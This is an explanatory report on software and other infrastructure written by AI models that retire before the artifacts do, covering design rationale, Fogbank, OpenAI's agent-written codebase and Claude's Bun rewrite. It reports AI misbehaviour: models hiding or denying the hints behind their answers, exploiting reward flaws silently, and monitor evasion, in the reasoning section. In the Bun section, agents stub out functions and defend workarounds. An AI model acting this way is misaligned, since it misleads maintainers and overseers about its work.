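# Long-lived infrastructure designed by AI models that will be retired before it is

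## Model lifetimes, artifact lifetimes and what is lost between them

AI models now write software, mathematical proofs and engineering documents that people intend to use for years or decades. Their suppliers usually withdraw the models much sooner, often little more than a year after release. A program can therefore stay in use many times longer than the model that wrote it, and a person or a later model has to repair it and take responsibility for it.

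Engineers faced a version of this problem long before AI, because people retire and teams break up. It is easy to confuse who changes a system, who checks it, and who knows why it works the way it does. A bank might have a contractor who changes its ledger program every month and an auditor who checks the totals every quarter, but nobody who can explain why the program rounds interest down.

An *artifact* is anything that someone designed and left in use, such as a codebase, a power plant, a communication protocol or a proof. A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces, which can be stored and used to run the model again. A *successor model* is any later model, from any developer, that takes over work on an artifact.

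### How long models stay in service

Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the retirement schedule for its Claude models, calls a model *deprecated* if it still works but has a retirement date and a recommended replacement. Once a model is *retired*, any program that calls it gets an error. Retirement ends only the service. The weights may still be stored, and Anthropic has committed to preserving them for the long term.

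OpenAI uses the word "shutdown" where Anthropic uses "retired". OpenAI's schedule lists 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for both GPT-5 and the reasoning model o3. In the table, each model's service starts on the date in its technical name, which is the release date or a few days earlier.

| Model | Date in name | Retirement date | Time in service | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 months | 60 days |
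| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 months | 62 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months | 61 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months | 61 days |
| OpenAI o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 months | 6 months |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models, and has recently given little more than that, as the table shows. OpenAI promises six months for its general models but only three for specialised variants, including its Codex models for writing code. Preview models may be retired with two weeks' notice.

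For current models, Anthropic publishes only the earliest date on which it might retire them. It will retire Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, "not sooner than" 9 November 2027, and Claude Opus 5.5 not sooner than 22 September 2027. These dates are a weak guide to when a model will actually be retired. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached its earliest retirement date on 15 October 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as active in late November.

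Programmers can also lose access to a model earlier than its developer's schedule suggests, because many of them use it through another company's product. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, dropped Claude Opus 4.6 from most of its functions on 1 September 2026, about seven months after the model's release (GitHub, 2026). Anthropic's own schedule has the model retiring no earlier than February 2027.

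Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. It acknowledges that retirement forces customers to migrate, takes away models that researchers were studying, and carries risks for safety and for the models' welfare. It does not list the effect on things the retired model built. Its advice to customers concerns programs that call a model, which break on the retirement date unless someone switches them to a replacement. A program that the model wrote keeps running, so nothing prompts its owner to ask who understands it.

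### How long artifacts stay in service

Infrastructure often stays in use for decades, far longer than an AI model. Banks and government offices still depend on programs written in COBOL, a business programming language that dates from 1959. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, recorded its first collisions in 2009, and its operators plan to run it into the early 2040s. The software that turns its detector signals into physics results has to last that long or pass to new maintainers before then. The W76, an American submarine-launched nuclear warhead, entered service in 1978, and the government's refurbishment programme is meant to keep it in service until at least 2040. Nuclear power plants can be licensed for a total of sixty years or more.

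The sixty-year life of a plant would span about 55 successive model generations if each served 13 months, as Claude Opus 4 did, or about 29 if each served 25 months, as Claude 3 Haiku did. These figures are crude because they assume that developers will go on retiring models at the pace of 2026, which nobody can know about the 2080s. But even if models served four times as long as Opus 4 did, the plant's life would span about fourteen generations, compared with about two human careers of thirty years each.

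### What the builders of a program know

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur gave an influential account of what a handover can lose. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' heads of how the program deals with some part of the world, and that the program text and documentation are secondary. He took the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person who has a theory can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

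Naur's main evidence is the history of a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a particular machine. Group A wrote a good one. Group B wanted to extend it to a larger language on another computer, and contracted with group A for the annotated program text, extensive written discussion of the design, and advice in person. Group B was highly motivated, yet in several major cases it failed to use facilities that the compiler already offered and the documentation discussed at length. It instead proposed patches that would have destroyed the structure's power and simplicity. Members of group A spotted these cases instantly and proposed simple solutions within the existing design. Other programmers then took over the compiler without group A's help. About ten years later, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible but that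 shapeless additions had made it ineffective.

According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can do three things that others cannot do from the documents alone: explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world, justify why each part is as it is, and fit a new demand into the design by seeing how it resembles what the program already does. The last ability matters most for old code. Many different edits will produce the same correct behaviour and pass the same tests, but only someone with the theory can tell whether an edit extends the design or is merely stuck on to it.

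Naur therefore described programs as living or dead. A program lives as long as a team that has its theory controls the changes to it, and it dies when that team dissolves. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results, so its death shows only when someone asks for a modification and nobody can respond intelligently. Newcomers can join a living program by working alongside people who already know it, much as a pupil learns an instrument. Naur called reviving a dead program from its documentation alone "strictly impossible", although he then softened this to costly and likely to yield a theory different from the original. He thought a new team would usually do better to discard the program text and solve the problem afresh.

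That is a strong conclusion to rest on two cases, the compiler and an industrial monitoring system of some 200,000 lines, which Naur knew from his own work or from people close to it. His argument for impossibility also depends on the claim that nobody can write down rules for the similarities a programmer has to recognise, just as nobody can for what makes two faces alike. In 1985 that was a good reason to doubt that any machine could take over a program. It is a much weaker objection to trained models, which recognise faces and tunes without having been given the criteria. Naur may well have described the loss correctly but been wrong that it cannot be reversed. Experiments are needed to find out whether a successor model can rebuild a theory from text.

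Naur's "theory" also includes different kinds of knowledge, some of which survive a handover better than others. A payment program might, for example, wait thirty seconds before retrying a failed transfer.

| Kind of knowledge | In the payment program | Where it usually survives |
|---|---|---|
| What the artifact does | It retries failed transfers and never pays twice | Specification, test suite, plain observation |
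| How it does it | A timer, and a number that identifies each transfer | The code |
| Why the designers made it so | The receiving bank can take 25 seconds to confirm | Comments, design documents, memory |
| What they tried and rejected | A ten-second wait, which caused double payments | Old discussions, records of failed tests |

A *specification* states what an artifact has to do, but not how, and a *test suite* is a set of automatic checks that a program behaves as expected in chosen cases. The lower two rows make up the *design rationale*. A maintainer who has only the upper two can keep the program running and could even rewrite it in another language. The missing rationale becomes a problem when circumstances change. If the receiving bank starts confirming within two seconds, somebody will want to shorten the thirty-second wait, and the maintainer can't tell from the code whether that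 figure was a calculation, a guess or a legal requirement.

Something similar happened to the B61, an American nuclear bomb. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, describes the case in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009). Engineers refurbishing the bomb tested it against military requirements from the 1960s. One requirement had been preserved intact but was no longer justified, because it described conditions that the armed forces no longer used. The military command responsible took two years to tell the engineers this and another two to change the requirement. Meanwhile, the engineers had spent time and money on a substitute material that, according to GAO, a proper review of the requirements might have made unnecessary.

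A reason can also be missing from an artifact because it lies in the relation between two parts. Dorigo, Vischia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Co-Design of Scientific Experiments and Industrial Systems*, study particle detectors and other instruments whose hardware and software designers ought to optimise together. They illustrate the coupling with a simple function to minimise:

f(h, s) = A(h) + B(s) + hᵀMs

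h stands for the hardware settings and s for the software settings, A and B measure how good each is alone, and the matrix M describes how they interact. If M is zero, a later team can retune the software without considering the hardware. Otherwise, the best s depends on h, and a software setting that looks poor alone may be right for the installed detector. Thirty years later, a maintainer can read h from the machine and s from the code, but neither contains M. Without M, the maintainer cannot tell which oddities in the software are mistakes.

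### Fogbank: a human team that could not repeat its own work

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76 warhead. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it until 1989, then shut down the production line. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which manages the American nuclear stockpile, decided to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office found that NNSA had kept few records of the process from the 1980s, that almost all the staff with production expertise had retired or left, and that only a small pilot plant remained of the original facilities.

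NNSA recognised the danger and planned to build a new facility early, practise meanwhile in the pilot plant, and look into a substitute material. It soon dropped the substitute, partly because the Navy preferred a material with a record in nuclear tests and partly because the agency had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. In a review of an earlier warhead programme, NNSA had itself warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong. The new facility opened about a year late. In March 2007 the final batches turned out to have problems, a crash effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008.

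The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* quotes and summarises an account of the cause published in 2009 in a journal of the Los Alamos National Laboratory, which had designed the W76. Most of the original personnel had gone, so the new team reconstructed the process from historical records, and the modern version yielded a purer product than the old one. The original purification step had left behind some of a particular contaminant, which subtly altered the material's structure, and a later production step relied on that alteration. Nobody in the 1980s had documented, tested for or controlled this dependence. Once the new team understood it, they worked out the right concentration of the contaminant, added it deliberately as a separate step, and monitored it.

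Poor record-keeping, often blamed for the loss of knowledge about Fogbank, was only part of the cause. NNSA had lost facts about the process that its former staff knew but nobody had written down. Better files, or interviews before the experts left, would have saved those facts. But the original makers could not have recorded or passed on the role of the impurity. Their production line had failures, but it turned out usable material for years without anyone who worked on it knowing that this depended on the impurity. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* repeats a common division of knowledge into explicit, which people can put into words and store in documents, and tacit, which they have not formulated and perhaps cannot. The role of the impurity does not fit comfortably into either category.

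Naur's compiler is a case at the other extreme, where the knowledge was written down but readers failed to see how it applied to their problem. Unwritten knowledge needs to be recorded before the people who have it leave. When readers do not absorb what is written, they need a teacher, or the document needs a better reader. Knowledge that nobody ever had can come only from experiment. For example, NNSA learned from its pilot plant work that certain techniques strongly affected the quality of the product, and GAO criticised the agency for letting funding for that work lapse after 2003.

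The cost of the lost knowledge is harder to establish than the usual retellings suggest. GAO put the overrun at $69 million, but only $22 million of that went to solving the production problems. Another $23 million went to developing a substitute material after all, and $24 million kept the warhead assembly plant in Texas on stand-by. GAO also noted that the new facility opened a year late, which almost exactly matched the programme's delay, and it blamed management more than lost knowledge. NNSA dated successful production from spring 2008. By August 2009, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported, the agency was denying that Fogbank was holding up deliveries to the Navy.

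### When the designer is a model

Group A could advise group B because its members remembered building the compiler. A *coding agent*, an AI model that reads, writes, runs and tests code by itself over many steps, keeps no memory of a finished job unless somebody stores a record of it. Without that record, the same model returns to its own code the next day as a newcomer. In Naur's terms, the team dissolves at the end of every session. Much of the loss therefore happens long before the model is retired, and keeping it in service longer would do little to prevent that loss.

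However, far more of a model's work than a person's passes through text. The *session record* is the saved prompts, tool calls, outputs and visible reasoning from which an artifact came. It can include the failed attempts that human designers seldom write down, and a company can store it cheaply. Its value is less certain, because visible reasoning may leave out the real grounds for a choice, and group B's experience shows that having documentation does not guarantee that people will use it.

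Another difference is that NNSA could not copy a retired chemist, whereas a developer can run many copies of a model at once, all with the same skills and, presumably, the same blind spots. While the model is in service, an artifact's owner can give the code and the session record to an exact copy of the designer and ask about them. After retirement, generally only whoever holds the weights can do this, although OpenAI offers some customers dedicated capacity beyond the shutdown date. The copy would have the designer's general abilities and habits, but it would have no information about the particular job beyond what somebody had saved.

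None of this helps with accidental dependencies like Fogbank's, which are common in software. A program may depend on a list that happens to come back in alphabetical order, or on a slow step that happens to give another step time to finish. If the model never noticed the dependency, neither its weights nor its reasoning will contain an explanation. Unlike NNSA, software maintainers who have kept an exact copy of the original program and the system it ran on can run the old version beside the new one and look for the point where the results diverge.

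## OpenAI's million-line codebase: recording reasons for later agents

In late August 2025, a small team at OpenAI started an empty repository (the store for a codebase, its documents and its change history) and decided that no person would write any of the code in it. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) gives the account of the engineer who imposed this rule. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used GPT-5 and a few existing templates to write the first files, then wrote the product, the tests, the documentation and the scripts that manage the repository. After five months, the codebase had about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 sets of changes, an average of nearly 700 lines each. The number of engineers directing the agents grew from three to seven. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI used the product, a desktop application in which AI agents do office work.

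An engineer starts a change by describing a task. Codex writes the code, reviews it, asks other agents to review it and answers their comments until they have no more. People may read the change before it is merged but don't have to. In Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, an interview published in April 2026, Lopopolo said that most human review now came after merging, when he read a sample of the code to see what the agents were struggling with. A person still had to approve a trial run of the application before each release.

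Codex changes the code, and other agents and automated tests do most of the checking, but it is less clear who knows why the code is the way it is. Lopopolo told Latent Space that he had "lost track very often" of its actual state. Once, a colleague had an agent replace the team's browser-testing connection with a small background program, and Lopopolo kept working without knowing about the change. The seven engineers met for 45 minutes every day, largely to tell one another how the system had changed. In Naur's terms, no one on the team had the whole theory of the program, even while all its builders were still there.

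### Six models in eight months

GPT-5's public shutdown in December 2026 comes less than sixteen months after the first commit (a saved change to the repository), although OpenAI may still have the model internally. The team moved to newer models long before the shutdown, working through GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3 and 5.4. By the end of April 2026, Lopopolo was telling Aakash, in *How PMs ship 100K lines of code at OpenAI, with Ryan Lopopolo*, how GPT-5.5 had changed the work. The post names GPT-5 as the first model, but Lopopolo told Latent Space that the team started with Codex Mini, a much weaker model.

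Some of these model changes led to changes in the codebase. With GPT-5.2, Codex waited for slow scripts to finish. GPT-5.3 could run commands in the background and was less likely to wait, so the team reworked the build system, which turns the source code into a running program, to finish in under a minute. This took three changes of build tool in one week. When the interviewers asked why the limit was one minute, Lopopolo said that it was a nice round number and the team was able to hit it. A maintainer who finds that limit in ten years would want to know that the figure was arbitrary and that the team sped up the build because one model was less likely to wait, but the build scripts alone would not show either fact.

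Output rose with each model. Lopopolo put it at three and a half merged changes per engineer per day in December 2025 and five to ten in January, after GPT-5.2 arrived. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026), in *Open-source spec para sa Codex orchestration*, reported that the approach had worked but that switching between agents had worn people out. The team therefore built Symphony, a program that assigns an agent to every open task and leaves people to review the results. The method has also spread within the company. According to InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026), OpenAI's Brian Yang told a conference in November that his team had built ChatGPT's advertising product without human-written code. He listed sloppy code and unsafe actions by agents among the failures.

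All of this comes from people at OpenAI, which sells Codex. In *Harness Engineering*, Böckeler (2026) pointed out that the company has an interest in persuading others that AI can maintain code. She also found that the measures in Lopopolo's post protected the internal quality of the code, but she wanted an account of how the team verified that the product did what it should. The post describes Codex driving the application through a browser and filming a bug before and after the repair, but it gives no defect rates, so an outsider can't tell how well the checking worked.

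### Where the team puts its reasons

Codex has no memory of earlier tasks, so it can use only what it finds in the repository. Lopopolo writes that anything in a chat thread or an engineer's head effectively doesn't exist for it. The team therefore moved its discussions and decisions into text files next to the code.

The team first put all its guidance in one large manual, AGENTS.md, a file that Codex reads automatically at the start of a task. The approach failed partly because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and the manual crowded out the task and the code. Because every rule appeared to be important, agents stopped looking for the ones that applied and imitated whatever code was nearby. Rules went out of date, people stopped maintaining them, and agents couldn't tell which were still valid. A program also couldn't easily check one long block of text for freshness,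 ownership or broken links. Newer models accept far more text, which eases the crowding but doesn't keep the rules up to date.

OpenAI replaced the manual with an AGENTS.md file of about a hundred lines, which contains guidance on how to approach a task and where to look for more information.

| Record | What it holds | How the team keeps it usable |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | A working procedure and pointers to other documents | Keeps it to about 100 lines |
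| Architecture guide | A map of the product's areas and the layers within them | Automatic checks block code that breaks the layering |
| Design documents | Design choices and the team's core beliefs | An index shows the verification status |
| Execution plans | Steps, progress and a log of decisions for complex work | Agents update plans as they work, and the team keeps finished ones |
| Quality grades | A grade for each area and layer, with known gaps | Background agents reassess the code and update the grades |

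Execution plans come closest to recording design rationale. For a small change, Codex makes a light, temporary plan. For a complex one, it writes a longer plan, adds to it as it works and saves it in the repository with the code. OpenAI's published template has a place for each decision, with its rationale, date and author, and a separate place for surprises found during the work. Lopopolo told Aakash that the team keeps every execution plan. An agent that follows the template would therefore record much of what the members of Naur's group A kept in their heads, at least where the agent noticed it was making a decision. It would still not record a dependency it hadn't noticed, such as Fogbank's impurity.

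The team also automated the upkeep of the documents. Programs check that they are current, linked to one another and correctly structured. By April 2026, each document included the identifier of the last code version for which it was known to be correct. If Codex edited one document, the build failed until Codex had also updated the documents linked to it. A "doc-gardening" agent runs regularly, looks for documents that no longer match the code's behavior and proposes fixes.

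These checks only compare documents with code, so they would have passed the B61 bomb's obsolete requirement, whose paperwork was intact. A repair can also change the document when the error is in the code. If an agent accidentally removes a safeguard, the gardening agent may notice that a document still describes it and edit the document to match the code. That edit removes the most visible sign that the safeguard was intended. The old text survives in the repository's history, but a maintainer would have to look for it there.

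When a written rule isn't enough, the team turns it into an automatic check, with instructions for complying in the error message. One check fails the build if text for users contains straight quotation marks, because these annoyed the team's designer. After an outage caused by a missing time limit on a network call, Lopopolo had Codex fix the fault and add a rule to the reliability documents requiring a time limit on every network call. An interviewer at Latent Space worried that such rules persist everywhere, including where somebody later needs an exception. A check also preserves a rule more reliably than the reason for it. Without a note about the designer's taste, a future agent may treat the quotation mark rule as a technical necessity.

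The team's early failures suggest that the written constraints matter. Codex copies patterns in the repository, including bad ones, and the engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up the results by hand. They now have background agents look for violations of a set of "golden principles". Before the engineers had written down what good structure meant for this codebase, the designer asked Codex for a feature that runs tasks on a schedule. Codex put part of the scheduler in the user interface code, and the team threw the change away.

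Lopopolo's team has tested one document more rigorously. To release Symphony, it asked Codex to write a specification from the private code. A second Codex, with no access to that code, built the system from the specification, and a third compared the result with the original and corrected the specification. The agents repeated this until the system built from the specification closely matched the original. This is a good test of whether a document describes what a system does. But a specification could pass it without giving any reasons for the design, because the second agent only has to build the system, not decide which parts are safe to change.

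Lopopolo admits that the team does not know "how architectural coherence evolves over years in a fully agent-generated system". Five months was too short to find out, and the later interviews reach only the eighth month. There is little evidence from elsewhere in the field. Zaninotto (2026), in *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026*, examined 246 open-source repositories and 57 publications on the tools and documents that surround coding agents. The one proper measurement he singled out compared eight such set-ups using the same model on the same 25 tasks, and success ranged from 68% to 88%. The comparison shows that these tools and documents affect the work an agent does today, but not that a decision log helps an agent that reads it five years later.

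### Why earlier schemes fell out of use

Designers have tried to record their reasons since at least 1970, when Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed the issue-based information system. Participants divided a design discussion into issues (questions to settle), positions (possible answers), and arguments for or against each position. Jeff Conklin and Michael Begeman later built gIBIS, a program that displayed the discussion as a network, so that a reader could trace a choice back to the rejected options. The method required people to sort their remarks into categories while they were still working out what they thought, and they got little in return. In a 1988 paper on why software for groups fails, Jonathan Grudin observed that such systems often demand extra work from people who don't benefit. Design records fit that description because the designer writes them and a stranger benefits years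 later.

Michael Nygard asked for much less in *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). An architecture decision record is a page or two of plain text, stored with the code, that describes one important decision and its context, status and consequences. A team that changes its mind marks the old record as superseded and keeps it. Nygard wanted to spare newcomers from having to either accept or change old decisions blindly. The format became well known, but Buchgeher and colleagues found in *Using Architecture Decision Records in Open Source Projects* (2023) that about half of the GitHub repositories with such records had only one to five of them, apparently because those teams had tried the idea and stopped.

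Agents remove most of the clerical work that defeated these schemes. Codex writes a plan because it needs one to do the task, and it fills in forms without resistance. It can also record other people's decisions. *Codex主管Tibo*, by 龙玥 (Long Yue), reports an interview in which Tibo Sottiaux, who runs Codex at OpenAI, described the merger of Codex into ChatGPT. Codex had access to the project's chat channels and documents and compiled a running history of the discussions and decisions, which someone at the meeting would have had to do under Rittel's method.

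The incentive to keep records has also changed, which may matter more than the typing. Grudin's designer wrote for a stranger in the distant future. Agents forget everything overnight, so the record is useful the next morning to the same team that produced it. If the records are bad, the team will notice within days that its agents are repeating mistakes, which gives it an incentive to maintain the records they use daily. A recorded reason that nobody needs for fifteen years, such as the legal basis of a payment rule, gets no such regular test.

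Many reasons still have to come from people, and Lopopolo describes much of his work as getting engineers to say what they consider good, so that Codex can write it down. Somebody also has to judge whether a record is correct, and the team automated its reviews because human attention was scarce. The repository contains about 250,000 lines of Markdown, a simple document format, although some of these are prompts that belong to the product. No new employee will read all that, so people will depend on an agent to find the relevant passage. Latent Space estimated that the team's agents used a billion tokens (fragments of words) a day, worth some $2,000 to $3,000 at market prices. OpenAI gives its own engineers unlimited use, but a hospital or a county government that wants to copy the method would have to pay.

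### Saving the session as well as the summary

A decision log holds only what an agent chose to record, so the full session record may be worth keeping too. To improve its working methods, Lopopolo's team collects its members' Codex sessions in a central store, and agents review them every day to find where Codex lacked information. A maintainer could instead use the sessions to trace a puzzling line of code back to the one that produced it.

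Several formats aim to make that link. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification from the maker of an AI code editor, defines a small record that can accompany each change. The record lists the files and line ranges that an agent wrote, and can include the model's name and a link to the conversation. To trace a line, a maintainer uses the version history to find the change that last touched it, then opens that change's trace and finds the range that includes the line. An optional fingerprint of the text helps maintainers follow code that has moved. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) explains that ordinary version history shows that a line changed, but not whether a human, an AI or both changed it. In April 2026 Thoughtworks reported early interest in the format and rated it "Assess".

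Agent Trace would show which model wrote the first files of OpenAI's repository, a point on which Lopopolo's accounts differ. It would not record why the model wrote them that way. The format has no field for reasons, so any explanation would have to be in the linked conversation, and the link is optional. The specification also leaves the storage location of the records open. In its main example, the conversation is on Cursor's servers. If the vendor shuts down or deletes old sessions, the maintainer is left with the name of a retired model and a broken link.

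Other tools keep more of the material with the code. *agentdiff*, a small open-source program, writes a signed record into the repository with the agent, the model, the line ranges and an excerpt from the prompt. Checkpoints, from the start-up Entire, saves the agent's session alongside each commit. The Lore proposal instead puts the reasons in the commit message itself, with entries for constraints and rejected alternatives. Birkholz and Heldt (2026) have drafted a common format for the sessions, with separate entries for messages, tool use, reasoning and events. A shared format would matter for old code, because a saved session may outlast the program that saved it. The session would also be more useful if somebody kept the model's weights. All these schemes are new, and no maintainer has yet had to rely on one ten years later.

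The entry for reasoning may contain only a summary. OpenAI has withheld its models' raw reasoning from customers since it introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, and offers summaries instead. Anthropic began to return summaries, written by a different model, with its Claude 4 models in 2025. Both companies can also send the full reasoning in encrypted form, so that a customer's program can return it and let the model continue, but only the company can decrypt it. A customer may therefore archive reasoning that it can't read and that nobody may be able to use once the service has ended. People who run open-weight models on their own machines can save everything the model writes.

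### Whether the recorded reason is the real one

Even a model's complete reasoning can leave out what determined its choice. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested this with pairs of multiple-choice questions that were identical except that one contained a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, or an answer key hidden in the file's metadata. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had very probably caused the change, so the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

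The unfaithful explanations were longer on average than the faithful ones, so the models weren't leaving out the hint to save space. In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks with a planted flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six set-ups they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

Those models are now old, but later work has not removed the worry. The Anthropic study tested only whether models would volunteer that they had used a hint. *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (William Walden, 2026) extended the design by telling models to consider any unusual content in the prompt and allowing them to use hints. The models still denied relying on hints that had demonstrably changed their answers. This is closer to the position of a maintainer who asks an agent why it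 wrote something. A confident answer is weak evidence of what caused the choice, even when it comes from the model that did the work.

Existing code can work like a hint. Lopopolo found that Codex copies patterns from neighbouring files, so it may choose a design because a nearby file uses it. The reason recorded in the decision log might instead be the design's reliability, which could be a sound engineering reason without being why Codex chose it.

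The hint experiments may, however, exaggerate the problem for large design decisions, because a model can copy a hinted answer without any visible work. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) distinguishes reasoning that merely rationalises an answer from reasoning that the model needs to reach it. When the tasks were hard enough to require written steps, models had much more difficulty hiding what they were doing. By that argument, an agent's record should be more trustworthy about how it divided a system into parts, a choice that takes many steps, than about why it set a limit to thirty seconds, although small constants and defaults are among the things that puzzle maintainers most.

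A session record also contains evidence that does not depend on the model's honesty, because the surrounding software saves the command and output of each test the agent runs. If the agent writes that it tried a ten-second wait and saw double payments, a maintainer can look for the test. If a complete record contains no such test, the agent at most considered the alternative without trying it. Summaries and decision logs usually omit these details, so the full record is worth keeping despite its size.

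A stated reason can also be useful when it had no influence on the choice. Suppose a model wrote the payment program, copied its thirty-second wait from another file and afterwards gave the bank's 25-second confirmation time as the reason. The maintainer can check that time by asking the bank or measuring the delay. If it is correct, it justifies the wait, even though the model copied the number. If the bank now confirms within two seconds, the stated reason no longer holds, but the other file may have used thirty seconds for a reason that also applies here and that the model never mentioned. The maintainer would therefore have to test a shorter wait before adopting it, as if the log had given no reason.

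## The Bun rewrite: replacing code instead of maintaining it

Lopopolo's team at OpenAI records its reasons so that later agents can maintain the code. Another option is to have a model rewrite old code instead of maintaining it. In May 2026 Anthropic's Claude translated Bun, a widely used program of 535,496 lines, from one programming language to another in 11 days. If owners can do that whenever they like, they may not need to know why the old code was written as it was.

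Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. It also installs packages, bundles code for websites and runs tests. Developers use it in place of Node.js, which is older and more common, and they now download it more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version alone in about a year, in the language Zig. The main account of the translation from Zig to Rust is his *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). He discloses at the start that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, that he and his team work there, and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the rewrite. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also runs on Bun.

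Sumner's reason for the rewrite was memory errors. A program has to free each piece of memory exactly once, after its last use. If it fails to, memory leaks, and if it does so too early or twice, it may crash or corrupt data. JavaScript frees memory automatically, but in Zig the programmer writes the clean-up wherever it is needed, and Bun mixes the two. Sumner lists thirteen such bugs and related crashes from the last Zig version. Rust, the new language, runs clean-up code automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs.

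He estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year to do the translation by hand, with no fixes or new features in the meantime. He says the team would never have done it.

### How the translation worked

Sumner began by talking to Claude for about three hours about how each pattern in the Zig code should be written in Rust. Claude turned the conversation into a porting guide. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, says the guide is 600 lines long and reproduces some of its rules. One bans Rust's usual libraries for input and output, because Bun handles both itself. Another requires agents to leave a note wherever they had to reorder code for Rust, so that people comparing the two versions would not be confused.

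The second document was a table of memory lifetimes. Agents went through every field of every data structure, traced how the program used it, and proposed how long the memory behind it had to stay valid. Two more agents reviewed each proposal. Zig programmers can keep this information in their heads, but Rust requires it in the code, so for some fields the table may have been the first written record of it.

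Sumner then tried the method on three of the 1,448 Zig files before starting on the rest. Within two minutes of starting the full run, agents sharing a copy of the repository used commands that set aside or erased one another's work. He banned those commands and split the agents among four copies, with sixteen agents on each.

For each change, one agent wrote the code and at least two others reviewed it. Reviewers saw the change but not the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. Sumner argues that whoever writes code wants it accepted, and that this is true of Claude as well as people. During translation, reviewers also checked the Rust against the original Zig.

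None of the new code had run yet. The first attempts to compile it produced about 16,000 errors, which the agents worked through one part of the program at a time. Some agents removed errors by replacing functions with empty stand-ins, and wrote long comments to defend their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. This was a sensible rule against excuses, but it could also discourage comments that would help a later maintainer.

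The last step was to get the test suite to pass. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23, and on 14 May every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner says the team didn't skip or delete any tests. He merged a change that added just over a million lines. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices.

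The human share of the work is hard to measure. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside analysis of the change history, attributes 88 of 6,755 commits to Sumner's computer because their timestamps use Pacific time, while the agents' use universal time. This count leaves out most of his work, which was reading the agents' output and changing their instructions.

Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June. In July, Willison (2026) found an unreleased Bun version number in his own installation. The first stable release, Bun 1.4, followed on 20 August, about six weeks after the date Sumner had announced. By the end of October, the hosting company Trigger.dev was running its customers' tasks and its own code on it (Allam, 2026, *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier*).

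### A bug that review caught

Sumner gives three examples of bugs that the reviewers found before the merge. One concerns the pipes through which Bun exchanges data with other programs. To close a pipe, Bun calls libuv, a library written in C, which doesn't finish the job at once. The agent's translation compiled, but it would have failed as follows:

1. The Rust code keeps the pipe in a `Box`, a container that frees its memory automatically when the surrounding block of code ends.
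2. It asks libuv to close the pipe. libuv notes the pipe's address for later and returns.
3. The block ends, and Rust frees the memory.
4. On the next turn of its loop, libuv uses the old address, where there may now be something else. It then calls a function in Bun that frees the same memory a second time.

The repair was to call `Box::leak`, which turns off the automatic clean-up, so that only the last function frees the memory.

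The bug came from a feature that made Rust attractive, its automatic freeing of memory. Zig frees nothing at the end of a block unless the code explicitly tells it to, so the original programmers had no reason to write down that libuv still needed the memory. That omission began to matter when the code was translated to Rust. Rust's compiler could not catch the bug because it cannot check what a C library will do with an address.

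The reviewer could supply the missing fact because libuv is public and well documented, so a model can be expected to know how it behaves. Reviewing a change without its author's reasoning works well when the change depends on public knowledge like this, but it would work much less well if the change depended on something only Bun's developers knew, such as a limit they had chosen for one customer.

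### What got past the tests

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one. The team had fixed them all, and he describes four in detail.

| Part of Bun | Zig version | Rust version | What users saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reloading pages during development | An assertion (a built-in check) always ran the code inside it | Release builds dropped the assertion and the code inside it | Reloading broke in some React projects |
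| Reading text | Ignored an odd byte at the end | Stopped the program | Crashes on some files |
| Storing long file names | Room for 8.4 million | Room for 270,272 | Crashes in large projects |
| Coloured output | Handled colour codes before inserting a name | Handled them afterwards | A stray letter after package names |

All of these got through two reviewers and a test suite that makes more than a million checks. Sumner writes that most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

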